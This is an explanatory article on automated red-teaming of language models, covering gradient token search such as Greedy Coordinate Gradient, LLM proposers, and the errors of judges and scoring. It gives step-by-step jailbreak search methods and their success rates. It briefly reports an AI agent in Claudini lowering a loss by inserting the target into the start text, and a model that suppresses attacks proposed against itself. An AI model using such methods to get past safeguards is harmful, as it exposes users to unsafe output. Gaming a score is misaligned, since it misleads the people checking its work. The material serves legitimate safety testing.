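# Combining language-model proposals with gradient search in automated red-teaming

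## Two ways to search for unsafe behaviour in a language model

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". When the system is a language model, the tester looks for inputs that lead to unsafe replies, such as an insult or a stranger's telephone number. The model under test is called the target model, and an input together with the unsafe reply it produces is called a failure.

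People first searched for unsafe behaviour by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Writing attacks by hand is slow and covers only the attacks the writers think of. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called red-teaming "a very hard exploration problem", since the search space is every possible combination of text.

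Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for inputs that make a language model behave unsafely. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes each such search as having a space of inputs, a goal and an operation that leads from one input to the next. The operation can be a request to a second language model, the proposer, which writes or rewrites inputs. It can also be a calculation on the target model's internals that selects individual words to replace. The two methods need different access to the target model and find different inputs, and a search can use both.

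### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

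$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}),$$

where the first *n* tokens are the input and the next *H* are the reply. If a three-token reply has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is 0.02. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm of this number and call it the loss, so a lower loss means a likelier reply. The loss is useful to a search because it moves long before the reply does. An input can double the probability of a reply that the target model still never gives.

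A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, how fast the result rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns. Red-teaming keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input.

Tokens get in the way here, because nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The usual device is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 in that token's place. The model can calculate with such a row, so every place in it has a slope. Replacing token *a* with token *b* moves the 1 from one place to another, and the estimated change in the loss *L* is the difference between the two slopes:

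$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}.$$

This is only an estimate, because a slope is accurate only for tiny changes and swapping a token is a larger one. But it saves a lot of computation. An input of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about a million single-token replacements. Checking each one exactly would take about a million runs of the model (forward passes). Estimating all of them takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the slopes.

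### Searching with a proposer

The proposer search dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot at DeepMind. The proposer was the same underlying model, prompted to continue a list of questions to put to someone. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, acted as the judge, the part of the system that decides whether a reply is unsafe. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of half a million questions, or 18,444 of them, and no person had written any of the questions.

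This search needs only the target model's replies. Perez and colleagues deliberately assumed no access to the weights, so the method can be used on a model that a tester can reach only through a company's interface. It also produces readable inputs. Perez and colleagues wanted questions that a real user might ask, and they contrasted these with the nonsensical strings that gradient methods tend to find. A readable failure is easier to learn from because a developer can see what the question was about.

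Later proposers hold long conversations instead of asking single questions. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) aims to improve audits in which an auditor model plays the user over many turns, the target model replies, and another language model scores the exchange.

A proposer gets a score for each whole question, though, with no measurement of which word made one question score better than another.

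### Searching with the gradient

The gradient supplies that measurement. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one-hot estimate as a way to fool text classifiers. In one example, a classifier labels a news story about the centenary of a South African township as world news, with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of the word "mood" to a capital P makes the classifier label the story as science and technology, with 95% confidence.

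*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, to study them rather than attack them. It tested whether a model trained only to fill in blanks could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The program added a few tokens after each review and adjusted them so that the model would fill the blank with a word that fit the review. At each step, it used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, ran the model with each one, and kept the best. With the resulting tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% using a phrase the researchers had written. Zou and colleagues later adapted the method to chat models that refuse harmful requests, and most gradient searches discussed below build on their token-replacement algorithm.

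Gradient search therefore needs the target model's weights, or at least a program that can run backward passes through them. It makes fine changes, checks each one exactly, and finds inputs that no writer would think of, most of which are unreadable. A search can penalise unreadable text, but the inputs it finds then tend to have a weaker effect. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for inputs that did not contain the word "dog" but made it the model's most likely next word. They measured readability by perplexity, which is low for ordinary text and high for gibberish. Their most readable successful input had a perplexity of 91 and put "dog" ahead of the next most likely word by 0.97 on the model's internal scale. The strongest input had a lead of 4.62 and a perplexity of 18,840.

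*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of search on mostly harmless tasks. In one task, the methods had to write inputs that activate a chosen feature of a model, a pattern in its internal calculations that responds to some word or theme. The language model GPT-4o worked from a description of the feature and some example texts. Among inputs about as readable as human writing, a gradient search with a readability penalty beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of the features. In another task, the methods had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a particular word became the likely continuation. GPT-4o, which was given the story and the word, did best. Neither task measures unsafe behaviour, but the results suggest that a language-model proposer does well when ordinary knowledge of language is enough to guess what will work, and poorly when the answer depends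 on details inside the target model.

### The evolutionary vocabulary

Researchers in evolutionary computation have combined broad and fine searches for decades. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a set of candidate solutions, changes them, and keeps the better ones for the next round. Its terms apply to red-teaming with little change.

| Evolutionary computation | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|
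| Candidate, or individual | One input for the target model |
| Population | The pool of inputs that the search holds at one time |
| Fitness | The score by which the search ranks inputs |
| Mutation | Making a new input from an existing one, for example by a proposer's rewrite |
| Selection | The rule that decides which inputs stay in the pool |
| Generation | One round of changing, scoring and selecting |
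| Local search | Gradient search on a single input |
| Memetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm with local search inside it) | The combination of proposer and gradient search |
| Surrogate | A cheap model that predicts the score, so that fewer inputs need the full evaluation |

Some red-teaming systems already use these terms. *REPRO* (2026) has a population, parent selection, mutation and crossover, in which a language model merges several candidates. The boundary between mutation and local search is partly a matter of choice. Thompson and colleagues formulated gradient search as an evolutionary algorithm in which each input has "children" that differ from it by one token. With a population of one and no readability penalty, their method becomes that of Zou and colleagues. In a combined search, it makes more sense to call the gradient part local search, because it works on one input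 in many small steps while the proposer makes the large changes.

Both kinds of search can use a surrogate, an approximation that stands in for a full evaluation. In an audit, the judge is often a large language model that has to read the whole conversation, which takes a lot of compute. Jao and Lampinen trained a linear formula to predict later judge scores from the target model's internal activity, and used it to decide which conversations to continue. A gradient is a narrower approximation because it estimates the effect of swapping a token in one particular input.

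The reason for combining the two searches has long been known in evolutionary computation. Jakob (2021), in *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully*, a guide based on thirty years of practice, observes that evolutionary algorithms search widely but are poor at converging on an optimum. Local search converges well, but it misses a better solution nearby if reaching it means passing through worse ones. Graham and colleagues describe the same problem in text, where reaching a better input may take several token changes at once, and a search that changes one token at a time finds no gain from any of them alone. A proposer can make several changes at once by rewriting the whole sentence.

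Some failures may escape both methods. Jakob warns that evolutionary algorithms are unlikely to find a lone peak in an otherwise flat landscape, because the flat region gives no information about where the peak is. Graham and colleagues encountered such a landscape when they trained models to give wrong answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Their gradient search recovered one-token phrases in 5.1% of cases and never recovered phrases of two or three tokens.

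### The combined loop

Put together, the parts make a loop. Real systems differ in the order of the steps and in how often each one runs.

1. The tester fixes the behaviour to look for, the judge, and the score that will rank the inputs.
2. The proposer writes a first pool of inputs.
3. The target model processes each input, and the search computes its score.
4. Selection keeps the better inputs.
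5. The proposer reads some of the survivors and writes changed versions.
6. Gradient search takes some or all of the new versions and improves them token by token, for a limited number of steps.
7. The judge examines the target model's replies to the results. The search stores any failures, puts the new inputs into the pool and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

For the "dog" task, a proposer might write a sentence about someone taking a lead to the park. Gradient search would then swap individual words to make "dog" a more likely continuation.

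Graham and colleagues built a loop of this kind for their internal features. Every 50 steps, GPT-4o read the current results of the gradient search and wrote new candidates, which the gradient search then refined. The combination beat the same gradient search without GPT-4o on 57% of the features and lost on 38%. Backward passes took up most of the computing time, so the calls to GPT-4o added almost nothing to it. The gain was modest, and these results don't show when a proposer is worth adding.

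Every input that the search evaluates requires at least one run of the target model, and often a call to the judge. A learned proposer reduces the number of evaluations needed to find failures when it tends to propose inputs from the regions where failures occur. Otherwise, it wastes evaluations or steers them to the wrong region.

The evidence for a saving is weaker than one might expect. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) started gradient searches for internal features from a text generated by a language model and from a string of random tokens. The generated text led to the better result in 62% of configurations. They chose these two starting points because they were the best and the worst of six in an earlier run, so the figure probably overstates the advantage of generated text in general. Repeated runs from the same start also gave very different results.

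Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 152 papers in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*. They concluded that language models help most when a problem's wording carries a lot of meaning, or when the model has one narrow job inside an established algorithm. The models did badly on numerical problems with many variables. They therefore seem better suited to finding attacks in plain language than strings like AutoPrompt's, but this is an inference, as the survey's experiments did not cover red-teaming.

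It can be hard to notice when a language model's search has been misdirected. In tests by Graham and colleagues, one feature responded mostly to the number 1, but its published description suggested something else. GPT-4o followed the description and failed to find inputs that activated the feature, while gradient search, which didn't use the description, found some. In red-teaming, a failure like this can make the target model look safer than it is. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that a model which proposes attacks on itself can suppress the search, so part of its apparent robustness comes from its behaviour as a proposer rather than from resistance to attack.

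## Choosing what the search is scored on

Both parts of a combined search optimize for a high score, so the tester has to choose the score first. The tester wants to know whether a careful person would call the target model's reply unsafe. But a search evaluates thousands of candidates, too many for people to read every reply, so it ranks the candidates by a quicker measure.

| Measure | What it takes | How it goes wrong |
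|---|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen opening to the reply | One run of the target model; it has a gradient | The target model gives the opening, then declines or writes something useless |
| The judge's verdict | A full reply and a call to the judge | The judge flags harmless replies or misses unsafe ones |
| A careful person's verdict | A full reply and a few minutes of reading | It costs too much to use on every candidate |

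Suppose, as a harmless test, that developers have trained a model never to write limericks, and a tester looks for inputs that make it write one. The search could score each input by the probability that the reply begins "Here is a limerick". An input can bring that probability close to 1 and still fail to produce a limerick, because the model may go on to say that it doesn't write them, or write a paragraph of prose. A judge that looks for short rhyming lines might mistake a nursery rhyme for a limerick, though a person would not.

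### The probability of an opening

Gradient search needs a score that changes smoothly with the input, such as the probability of a fixed string. A verdict on a finished reply doesn't change smoothly, so Zou and colleagues searched for inputs that made the model likely to begin its reply with a hand-written, agreeable sentence. Many later gradient searches used the same score.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, show what it leaves out. If *x* is the input, *o* the opening and *c* a continuation, then

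$$p(o\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(o\,c\mid x).$$

The sum runs over every continuation, safe or unsafe, so a search can raise the total by making harmless continuations likelier.

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 gradient-search attacks on four open models, using 50 harmful requests, and labelled all the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of attacks failed on each model. Inputs with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and off-topic replies, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. They then skipped the search and wrote the opening into the reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero, and let the model continue. The success rate was not much higher, so a stronger optimiser would not have solved the problem.

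Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which the search raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They call such a score inconsistent because improving it does not necessarily bring the search closer to a failure.

The score tracks refusal well. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used a judge that grades harm from 0 to 1 and found that replies fell roughly into three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but useless replies between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful replies above 0.5. As a gradient search ran, refusals became rarer, but the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed.

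Researchers have repaired the score in two ways. In one, Zhu and colleagues still scored the search on an opening for the model's reply, but chose that opening separately for each target model. They favoured openings that the model was already fairly likely to produce and tended to follow with a full answer. On Llama-3, this raised the attack success rate from 16% to 70%. That rate is the share of test behaviours or attempts that the judge counts as failures by the target model.

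Geisler and colleagues brought the judge's verdict into the gradient instead. The verdict *r*(*y*) on a reply *y* has no gradient, but the probability of that reply does, and an identity from reinforcement learning connects the two:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\,[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y)\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)\,].$$

At each step, the search collects up to four replies and gets the judge's score for each. It then changes the input to make the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely. With this score, the success rate on Llama 3 roughly doubled, and on a version with an added defence it rose from 2% to 50%. Generating and judging replies at every step takes a lot of compute. The search also optimises for the judge's score even where the judge is wrong.

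### False optima

In evolutionary computation, a false optimum is a point that is best by an approximate score but not by the original score (Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021, *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection*). Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) ran an evolutionary algorithm with an approximate score on two benchmark problems, and found that it converged on wrong answers when the approximation had false optima.

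A search is especially likely to find candidates whose approximate score is too high. The approximate score is the true score plus an error. Few candidates in a random sample have large errors, but a search keeps only those with the highest approximate scores, which can come from a high true score or from a large error in the candidate's favour. When real successes are rare, most survivors may have been kept because of the error. The search then makes variants of the survivors, and these tend to share the error. Scoring them again with the same approximation doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

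*Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (Bhattacharya, 2013) notes that an approximate score is rarely accurate everywhere, because candidates vary in many dimensions and few true evaluations are available. It therefore recommends using the true score alongside the approximate one throughout the search.

Altarabichi and colleagues tested whether it helps to check an approximate score against the true one. Their algorithm chose which columns of a dataset a classifier should use, and its approximate score was the accuracy of a classifier trained on a fraction of the rows. One version re-scored its best candidate on the full training data every ten generations and switched to a better approximation when the true score stopped improving. It reached higher accuracy than the version without this check on 10 of 14 datasets. The average gain was only 0.49 percentage points, which could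 be chance (p = 0.11), but on the larger datasets the checked version also took about 16% less time.

In that experiment, the easily computed score was closely related to the true score. The probability of an opening is less closely related to a person's verdict, so leaving out the check should do more harm in red-teaming. This is an inference from another field, without a direct test on language models.

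Gabor and Altmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems*, studied a setting closer to that of a judge. They used a surrogate model of a person's taste, and a genetic algorithm searched for items that the surrogate rated highly before offering them to the person. In tests that used mathematical functions in place of people, shorter searches between consultations reduced the risk of false optima. The later section on cheaper models discusses how to schedule the true evaluations.

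### The arithmetic of a rare failure

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real failures. The judge catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. It would then flag about 20 harmless replies and about 10 real failures, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
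|---|---|---|
| 10 real failures | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 harmless replies | 19.8 | 970.2 |

The judge flags about 29 candidates, and its precision, the share of those flags that are correct, is 32%. It classifies about 98% of all candidates correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

Accuracy is therefore a poor description of a judge. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% accuracy for its detector. If a detector misjudged 11% of each kind of reply in the example above, it would flag 118 candidates, of which 9 would be real. Experts validated the failures the paper reports, so its failure count doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy alone.

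These numbers describe a fixed set of candidates. A search does worse for two reasons, the first of which is that it makes many attempts. Suppose a target model never fails on some behaviour, the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, and the errors are independent. A search that tries up to 100 inputs and stops at the first flag will report a failure with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Across many such behaviours, the measured attack success rate would be about 87%, even though the model never failed.

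The other reason is that the search changes the mix of candidates. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 30% of replies that sound enthusiastic but contain nothing useful. Such replies were rare in the first pool, but the proposer reads the top scorers and writes more inputs like them, until these replies make up 500 of the next 1,000. Real failures double to 20, and the judge catches 19. It also flags 150 of the enthusiastic replies and about 10 of the remaining 480. Only 19 of about 179 flags are now correct, or 11%. The search has found more failures, but the judge's flags are less reliable, and the 2% error rate measured on the first pool no longer applies.

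### Measured errors

The crudest judge in common use searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this check with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of gradient search, averaging ten runs per request. On a small Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On a small Llama model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. A modified search raised the Llama model's phrase-check rate to 73.6%, which would have looked like an improvement to someone using only that check, but the GPT-4o rate stayed within the margin of error.

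Language-model judges also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared three judges with their own 800 hand labels. On Gemma-2, where about 10% of attacks had succeeded, the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%. The judges never mistook a direct refusal for a success, but they erred on incomplete and off-topic replies, which newer models gave more often. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had built the judges around the replies of older models.

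*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at replies that had already convinced one judge. Its researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They kept the replies that the judge StrongREJECT had flagged, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The text prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but the size of its balanced subset fits the counts.)

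Four other judges then scored a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless. One measure of a judge is the probability that it ranks a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, where random guessing would give 0.5. For JailJudge on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, this ranged across attacks from 0.48 for Geisler and colleagues' method, which uses a judge inside the search, to 0.64 for gradient search on an opening. This is consistent with the idea that optimising against a judge produces replies that are hard to judge, but it covers only one judge and one target model.

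These figures understate how well judges would do on all replies, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. But a search that uses a judge also removes the easy cases, because it keeps only the candidates that the judge has flagged.

The effect of repeated attempts also appears in the data. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 slight variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the methods shown, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

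### Behaviours that a tool can check

For some behaviours, a program can do most of the judging. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary programming requests that lead language models to write insecure code. Its judge was Semgrep, a static analyser, which checks code for patterns that match known weaknesses without running it. The search covered 25 types of weakness from a public catalogue.

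The proposer was a language model that turned each weakness into a realistic programming task and removed any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities. The target model then wrote code for the task several times. Across 250 such requests, Semgrep detected a weakness in the code 23% of the time on average, even when the request asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. In 12.7% of cases, the code was insecure and still passed its functional tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have accepted it.

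Because each verdict took little compute and was repeatable, Einstein and colleagues could estimate a failure rate for each request instead of recording a single yes or no. They kept running a request until the variance of the estimate fell below 0.015. A request that produces insecure code half the time needs 16 runs, and the estimate then still has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

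They used these rates to guide a random walk through similar requests. At each step, a language model rewrote the current request. The walk moved to the new version if its failure rate was at least as high as the current one's. Otherwise, it moved with a probability equal to the new rate divided by the current rate. This found insecure code up to twice as successfully as repeatedly rewriting the original request. Using the resulting 80,000 requests to improve the target models' standing instructions cut detected weaknesses by up to 48% on new tasks.

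Scoring with a tool can also produce false optima. Semgrep can detect only what its rules describe, and Einstein and colleagues used it to find the failures, improve the instructions and measure the result. Some of the 48% could come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer. The share of code passing functional tests stayed about the same, so the models did not get cleaner results simply by writing broken code. The SecureForge software can also run a second analyser, CodeQL, which would provide an independent check. The experiments covered only Python code written in a single turn.

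Most unsafe behaviours have no such tool, and a test can mix the two kinds of verdict. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models connected to outside tools, applied fixed rules to the recorded actions for some attacks and used a language-model judge for others. Success rates were higher under the judge than under the rules for all four models tested, averaging 83.3% against 76.7%. The measured rate therefore depends partly on how a test defines success, so a tester shouldn't combine the two kinds of result as if they meant the same thing.

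A tool's verdict has no gradient either, so a combined search for insecure code would need a target opening for its gradient steps, or the method of Geisler and colleagues with the tool replacing the judge.

### Keeping the score honest

The easiest protection is a second judge that has no influence on the search. It doesn't rank candidates, and the proposer never sees its verdicts. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first judge. Suppose, in the 1,000-candidate example, that a second judge with the same error rates checks the 29 flagged replies. If its errors are independent, it keeps 9 real failures and fewer than one false positive, so about 96% of what remains is real. If it makes exactly the same errors, the share of real failures stays at 32%.

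The evidence suggests that judges tend to share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a behaviour and were still wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. Adding similar judges is therefore a weak safeguard. A second judge of a different kind, such as a tool or a model with a different rubric, is more likely to make different mistakes.

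People should read a sample of the replies, drawn mostly from the top scorers, where false optima collect. A random sample of all candidates would be almost entirely refusals. If people read 50 flagged replies and find 16 real failures, the estimated precision is 32%, plus or minus 13 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a working search from one that mostly exploits the judge's errors. The tester should repeat this check during the search because precision can fall over time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If precision is one third and errors are independent, three flagged replies include at least one real failure 70% of the time.

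Missed failures are harder to measure. In the example, the 971 unflagged candidates contain 0.5 failures on average, so people would have to read about 2,000 such candidates to find one. Reading replies that scored just below the judge's threshold is a better use of their time.

The last choice is whether the score should grade severity. A yes-or-no verdict scores a vague hint and a complete answer the same, so it can't guide a search from one to the other. A graded score can, but a search that maximises the total score could fill its pool with useless replies. On the scale from 0 to 1 in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compliant but useless replies score up to 0.5, and ten replies at 0.4 add up to more than four at 0.9.

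Combining severity with other qualities in one score creates a similar problem. Wei and colleagues rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, give severity a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, and call a failure high-severity if its weighted total is 7 or more. A failure with a severity of 3 and 10 for the rest gets 7.2 and qualifies, while one with a severity of 10 and 4 for the rest gets 6.4 and doesn't. It is safer to rank failures by severity alone and use novelty and breadth to decide which ones to keep in the pool.

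## Setting up the gradient search over tokens

Zou and colleagues call their token-replacement algorithm Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It is "greedy" because at each step it adopts the best change it has tested, and a "coordinate" is one token position in the input.

### One step of the search

In the limerick test from the previous section, the input is a request for a limerick, followed by 20 tokens that the search can change. These tokens often start as exclamation marks. The loss is the negative log-probability that the reply begins "Here is a limerick".

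1. The target model processes the current input, and the program computes the loss.
2. A backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes, which should lower the loss the most.
4. The program draws 512 replacements at random from the shortlists. Each one changes a single token.
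5. The target model processes all 512 changed inputs, and the program computes the exact loss of each.
6. The changed input with the lowest loss becomes the current input.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the choices narrow quickly:

| Stage | Single-token replacements |
|---|---|
| All possible replacements (20 × 32,000) | 640,000 |
| On the shortlists (20 × 256) | 5,120 |
| In the random batch | 512 |
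| Adopted | 1 |

The batch contains a tenth of the shortlisted replacements and 0.08% of all possible ones. Testing it takes most of the compute, since each step needs 512 forward passes and only one backward pass. A common default is 500 steps, or 256,000 forward passes per request. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier variant took 5.7 seconds per step on one data-centre GPU, with a batch of 256. At that speed, 500 steps take about 48 minutes. To reduce this time, some methods filter the batch with a smaller model, as in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), which a later section covers.

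The batch mixes replacements from all 20 positions. AutoPrompt, the earlier method, picks one position in advance and uses the whole batch to test replacements for it. This seemingly small difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues tried to make the open chat model Vicuna produce 100 exact target strings. Their algorithm succeeded with 88 and AutoPrompt with 25. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever its chosen position has no good replacement.

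The batch doesn't include the current input, so the program adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when all of them are worse. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, as Geisler and colleagues point out. The program should save the best input it has seen and return that instead of the last one.

### What the gradient can predict

Inside the model, each token is a long row of numbers called its embedding, which works like a position in space. Suppose the current token has embedding *e<sub>a</sub>*, the candidate has embedding *e<sub>b</sub>*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss at that position. The estimated change in the loss is

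$$\Delta L\approx g\cdot(e_b-e_a)=\lVert g\rVert\,d\cos\theta,$$

where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and *θ* is the angle between the step and the gradient. This is the same estimate as the one-hot version in the first section.

The formula treats the loss as a straight line between two tokens a distance *d* apart, but the real loss curves. If its curvature never exceeds *M*, the estimate can be wrong by up to *Md*²/2, so doubling the distance quadruples the possible error. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, therefore searches only among tokens close to the current one.

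The standard shortlist ranks tokens by predicted reduction and ignores that the possible error grows with the square of the distance. With a gradient of length 1, a candidate at distance 3 that points only roughly downhill has a predicted reduction of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, while one at distance 1 that points almost straight downhill has a predicted reduction of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The shortlist ranks the distant token higher, although its possible error is nine times as large.

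Exact evaluation corrects many of these mistakes. In the "dog" task, the gradient might predict that "parcel" will lower the loss by 0.9 and "lead" by 0.5. If the forward passes then show that "parcel" raises it by 0.2 and "lead" lowers it by 0.7, the program adopts "lead". But exact evaluation can't recover a good token that the shortlist left out, or find two changes that help only when made together.

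### How accurate the gradient has to be

Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks tokens, using 50 internal features of a small open model. They took inputs from earlier searches and tested replacement tokens from the gradient's top 1,024. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across that range, though the largest gains came mostly from near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked ones helped more often. The gradient was therefore useful for discarding poor tokens, but not much use for predicting which of the remaining ones would help. It also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

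Even a rough ranking can help a lot. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of all replacements lowers the loss. A random batch of 512 then has a 40% chance of containing at least one. If the shortlists raise the share to 1 in 100, the chance is over 99%. If 1 in 50 of all replacements lowers the loss, a random batch will almost certainly contain one, so the gradient adds little beyond finding larger improvements. The gradient should therefore matter most late in a search, when improvements are rare.

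In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the gradient needs to be by removing the backward pass. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the target model's internal activity during a forward pass. They kept the rest of Greedy Coordinate Gradient the same, including the exact evaluation of the batch. On HarmBench requests, the attack success rates with the predicted and real gradients were 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. These differences are all within the margin of error.

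The same researchers also ran attacks without exact evaluation. These attacks follow the gradient by changing the embeddings directly, which no user could do. The predicted gradient gave a lower success rate than the real one in all 18 combinations of method and model in the main experiment. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 72.1% with the real gradient and 18.7% with the predicted one. The contrast between the two kinds of attack suggests that exact evaluation makes a poor gradient good enough, although they also differ in other ways.

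With predicted gradients, the token search handled 1.5 to 3 times as many inputs per second. This implies that computing the real gradient had taken between a third and two thirds of the time, far more than expected for one backward pass alongside hundreds of forward passes. The share probably depends on the hardware and the code, so a tester should time the backward and forward passes separately before optimizing either. The formula that predicts gradients also has to be refitted for each target model and score. In the embedding attacks, the time saved exceeded the fitting time only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attacked inputs.

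On Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues varied how the search picked candidates, including at random instead of with the gradient, and which of two scores it used to select the best one. Random candidates did worst under either score. But random candidates selected by the judge-based score clearly beat the standard search, which uses the gradient and selects by the probability of an opening. A tester with limited time should therefore improve the score before the gradient.

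Anyone repeating this comparison should check what a paper means by a random baseline. Ciosek and colleagues tried one random string per request. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) replaced every token at random in each round, without building on earlier rounds, and stopped at the first success. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) went through the positions in turn, tested a batch of random tokens at each and kept the best. To measure what the gradient contributes, a tester needs this last kind of baseline, with the same batch size and computing budget as the gradient search.

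### Dependence on the start, and stagnation

The starting text can determine the result. Xu and colleagues ran an earlier variant called I-GCG on Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on every request when each search began from the result of an earlier successful search, but on 68% when searches began from a fixed text, even with twice as many steps per request. Results also vary by chance because the batch is random. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated searches from identical starting texts, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the highest activation they had on record for ordinary text.

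In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms to find a 15-token input that made a model produce 10 randomly chosen tokens. An agent running on GPT-5.5 noticed that the input was long enough to contain the target, so it put the target into the starting text. This reduced the loss to 0.09, lower than any real search in the comparison achieved, but did not improve the search itself.

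A paper that reports a gain should say where its searches started and compare methods from the same starting points. A tester who runs only one search per request can't tell whether a failure came from a resistant target model or an unlucky run. A few shorter runs from different starting points show how much the results vary.

The search can also get stuck at an input that no single replacement improves. In the log, the best loss then stays flat for many steps. The agents in *Claudini* added a rule that replaced some tokens at random after a set number of steps without progress. Another of their designs changed a few tokens, searched briefly from there and kept the result only if it had a lower loss.

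Another protection is to keep several inputs at once. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses gradient search to make text harder for translation systems. It starts with a real text and keeps 50 versions of it, including some chosen at random from outside the best, so that the versions don't all become alike. Each version gets 64 candidates per step, for a total of 3,200, about six times the usual batch.

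### What the resulting strings are like

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied the strings themselves, mostly with harmless target text. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find 20-token inputs that made a model write a given sentence from Wikipedia, a news headline or the first line of an office email. On Llama-2-7B, this worked for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the emails.

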